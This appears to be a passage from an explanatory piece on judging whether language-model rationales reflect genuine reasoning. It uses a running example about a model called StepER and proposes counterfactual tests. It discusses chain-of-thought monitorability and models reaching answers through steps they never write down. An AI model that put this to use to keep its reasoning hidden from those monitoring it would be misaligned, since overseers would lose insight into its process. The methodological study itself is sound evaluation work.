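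Some evidence also counts against relying on difficulty. Li and colleagues compared agreement in timing with how much writing a rationale improved accuracy for five of their models. The correlation was −0.42, so written reasoning tended to help most where its timing was least informative. This result depends heavily on the planning problems, and a rank correlation wasn't statistically significant, so it is only a reason for caution. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) further weakens the argument for newer models, because it finds that better base models and some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps.

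An evaluator can check whether the model needed to write a rationale by having it answer each question several times with the same passages but no rationale. Writing made a difference on the questions the model repeatedly gets wrong this way but gets right with a rationale. If StepER got 557 questions right and could answer 400 of them without a rationale, the integrity rate for the other 157 would be the one to report as evidence about its reasoning. Even on those questions, some of the benefit could come from the rationale's words rather than its argument, as Wang and Wei's results with shuffled rationales suggest.

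For many readers, it doesn't matter much whether the reasoning is genuine. Someone who doubts that the answer is Lacoste can check StepER's rationale by confirming where Massey studied and looking up the college's locations. Those two facts justify the answer however the model arrived at it.

How a model reaches its answers matters for predicting what it will do next. If StepER picks the only European place name it can find, it will do well until a passage mentions two. A high score on the current questions doesn't reveal this weakness, but a test that changes the college would.

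### Sound reasoning with an unwritten step

A low score can also mislead, because a model may use a fact without writing it down. Emmons and colleagues' instructions to their judge include a question about the hypotenuse of a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4. One sample response contains only the statement that the square root of 25 is 5. It earns 2 out of 4 for coverage because it leaves out where the 25 came from. The model may well have squared the two sides and added them correctly. The low rating is fair if a reader needs the missing steps, but it isn't evidence of bad reasoning.

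Levy and colleagues offer an analogy for how this happens. Someone has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word in each interval. They would write down whatever they needed to continue. If they could do two calculations in their head within ten seconds, they would need to write only the second result. Similarly, a program that worked out two Catalan numbers at a time might write only 1, 5 and 42 without making any mistake.

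A rationale in the running example could do the same by not naming the college: "Her college has a campus in Lacoste, France. So the answer is: Lacoste, France." A strict reader would give it 0, the same score as the invented rationale about art studies in the south of France, even though the model may have reached this answer by identifying the right college.

Suppose a model leaves out steps so often that its rationales pass only 70% of the time when it used the facts and 60% of the time when it didn't. By the earlier formula, a failure would lower the probability of genuine reasoning only from 50% to 43%, and a pass would raise it only from 50% to 54%. The score would be nearly useless as evidence about the model's process, though it could still be useful to readers.

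To test whether the model used the name of Massey's college without writing it down, the evaluator can change the passage about Massey to say she attended the Maddox Institute, keeping the passages about both colleges in the prompt. If the rationale now reads "Her college has a campus in Ghent, Belgium", the model must have used the college's name. Asking the model which college Massey attended wouldn't show this, since it might know the answer without having used it. Changing the rationale wouldn't help either, because the rationale leaves that step out.
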